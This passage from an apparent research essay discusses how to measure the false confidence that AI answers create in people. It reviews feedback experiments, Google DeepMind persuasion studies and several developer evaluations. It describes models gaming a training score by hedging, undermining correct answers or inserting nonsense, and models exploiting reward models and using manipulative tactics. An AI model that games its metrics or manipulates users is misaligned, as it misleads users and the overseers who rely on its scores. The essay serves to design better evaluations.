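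One group had an overconfident AI, whose answers were more likely right than wrong only when its confidence was above 75%. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in their first ten judgements and 19% in their last ten. Another group had an AI whose confidence was reversed, so high confidence was a sign of error. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never got clearly better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

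A study that stopped after ten judgements would have found that the overconfident AI badly misled people, while one that measured only the last ten would have found a much smaller problem. Which result is more relevant depends on how quickly users find out whether an AI was right. A programmer who runs the code may find out in seconds, but someone who asks about a contract may not find out for years, if ever, and is probably more like a participant at the start of the experiment.

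The experiment may also make learning look easier than it is. The AI always displayed its confidence as a number and had the same bias throughout, whereas a chatbot's tone is harder to read and can change with the next update. Nobody tested whether the learning lasted until the next day. Participants only accepted or rejected the AI's answers, so the results don't show whether they became better at stating how sure they were.

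The developer should therefore report results separately for early and late judgements, and give immediate feedback to a random half of the evaluators. Bringing all the evaluators back a week later to judge answers from a different model would show whether they had learned to be cautious in general or had learned one model's habits. If false confidence falls only with feedback, a single session without feedback may fairly represent users who rarely find out whether an answer was right.

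### Stopping a model from gaming the score

A developer who finds that a model causes false confidence will want to train it to cause less, and training tends to produce the behaviour that most easily improves the score. A model that hedges everything, like the vague version in the earlier example, can reduce false confidence to zero while giving useless answers.

A model can game the score in other ways. In the plain version of the 100 answers, 60 are correct, and the reader rates one group of answers at 80% and the other at 30%. An undermining version adds baseless doubts to every answer, so the reader rates the same two groups at 55% and 45%. A spoiled version replaces a random half of the plain answers with obvious nonsense, which the reader correctly rates at 0%. The last row of the table shows what the reader earns by acting on every answer rated above 75%, if a correct answer gains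 £25 and a wrong one loses £75.

| | Plain | Undermining | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confidence | 0 | −21 points | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Mean confidence on correct outputs | 70% | 53% | 70% |
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Earnings | £300 | £0 | £150 |

A developer who only minimised false confidence would choose the undermining version. The Brier score penalises both the undermining and vague versions, but it rewards the spoiled version because nonsense is easy to judge. Adding the number of correct answers exposes the spoiled version.

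The plain version ranks first on earnings in every case, since the vague version also earns nothing, but this ranking depends on the stakes. If a correct answer gains £50 and a wrong one loses £50, acting is worthwhile above 50%, and the undermining version earns as much as the plain one. The developer should report earnings at several stakes, or use the Brier score together with the number of correct answers. The final test should use evaluators whose ratings weren't used in training.

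### Simulated evaluators

Training on any of these scores would take far more ratings than people can provide, so developers will be tempted to replace evaluators with AI systems. Two studies have already found differences between AI stand-ins and people. Khan and colleagues' AI judge was overconfident about debates that had left people underconfident. Akbulut and colleagues found that Google's model used manipulative tactics more often in conversations with simulated users than with real participants, probably because the two groups behave differently. They also argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their view, which a simulation can't establish.

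An AI judge could match people's average confidence and still fail to measure the effect of persuasive wording. Suppose people are 65% sure after reading plain arguments and 85% sure after reading an equal number of persuasive ones. A judge that always reports 75% has the right average but misses the 20-point difference. To replace people, an AI judge would have to predict how their confidence changes with the wording, including for new models that write in new ways. Even then, a model trained against the judge could learn to exploit its mistakes, as happens with reward models. AI judges are better suited to choosing which few hundred of a model's answers people should examine.

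### What AI developers measure now

Of the developers considered here, Google has published the most detailed human experiments. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people, some of whom talked with a chatbot while the rest read flashcards. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people of a position and could use manipulative tactics. Google measured how far people's opinions moved on a numerical scale, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. On most measures the chatbot had a larger effect than the flashcards, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than the previous model.

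Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this method to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered public policies, investment funds or food supplements, and rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers counted how many people changed sides and how many became more committed to the side they already favoured. They also recorded choices that seemed to involve real money, and asked participants how knowledgeable, objective and helpful the model was.

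On policies and investments, the conversations were generally more persuasive than flashcards, but the advantage was less consistent on supplements. When the model was told to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its messages about policies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policies. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

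Moving from 60 to 90 on Google's scale counts as a strengthened belief, which is the closest any of these measures comes to false confidence. But the policy questions were matters of opinion, and the funds and supplements were fictional, so nobody could tell whether the extra certainty was justified.

Other developers have used less direct measures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the time against a small model, which is little evidence of its effect on people. xAI also measured the model's calibration, but not that of people evaluating its outputs. On a set of very hard exam questions, Grok 4.20's calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.58 for Grok 4.

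In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for tracking severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate its models' persuasive abilities, which had already reached "medium" risk on OpenAI's scale.

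Outside the companies, the research group FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request. A refusal test can identify a model that will produce propaganda on request, but not one that unintentionally makes its mistakes sound convincing.

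These priorities make sense for companies worried mainly about misuse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone exploits a model's abilities to cause large-scale harm. False confidence can arise without anyone misusing the model, so a programme built around misuse can easily leave it out.

Google's experiments would need only modest changes to measure false confidence. Google already assigns participants to groups at random, records their views before and after, and has the model argue for different sides. It would also have to ask factual questions with known answers and have participants state probabilities. With only one judgement per person, detecting a 5-point difference in false confidence would take about 1,500 people in each of two groups, and Akbulut and colleagues had over 3,000 in each of three. The materials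 would need a bigger change, because the policy experiments used only three topics per country and a calibration study needs a few hundred.
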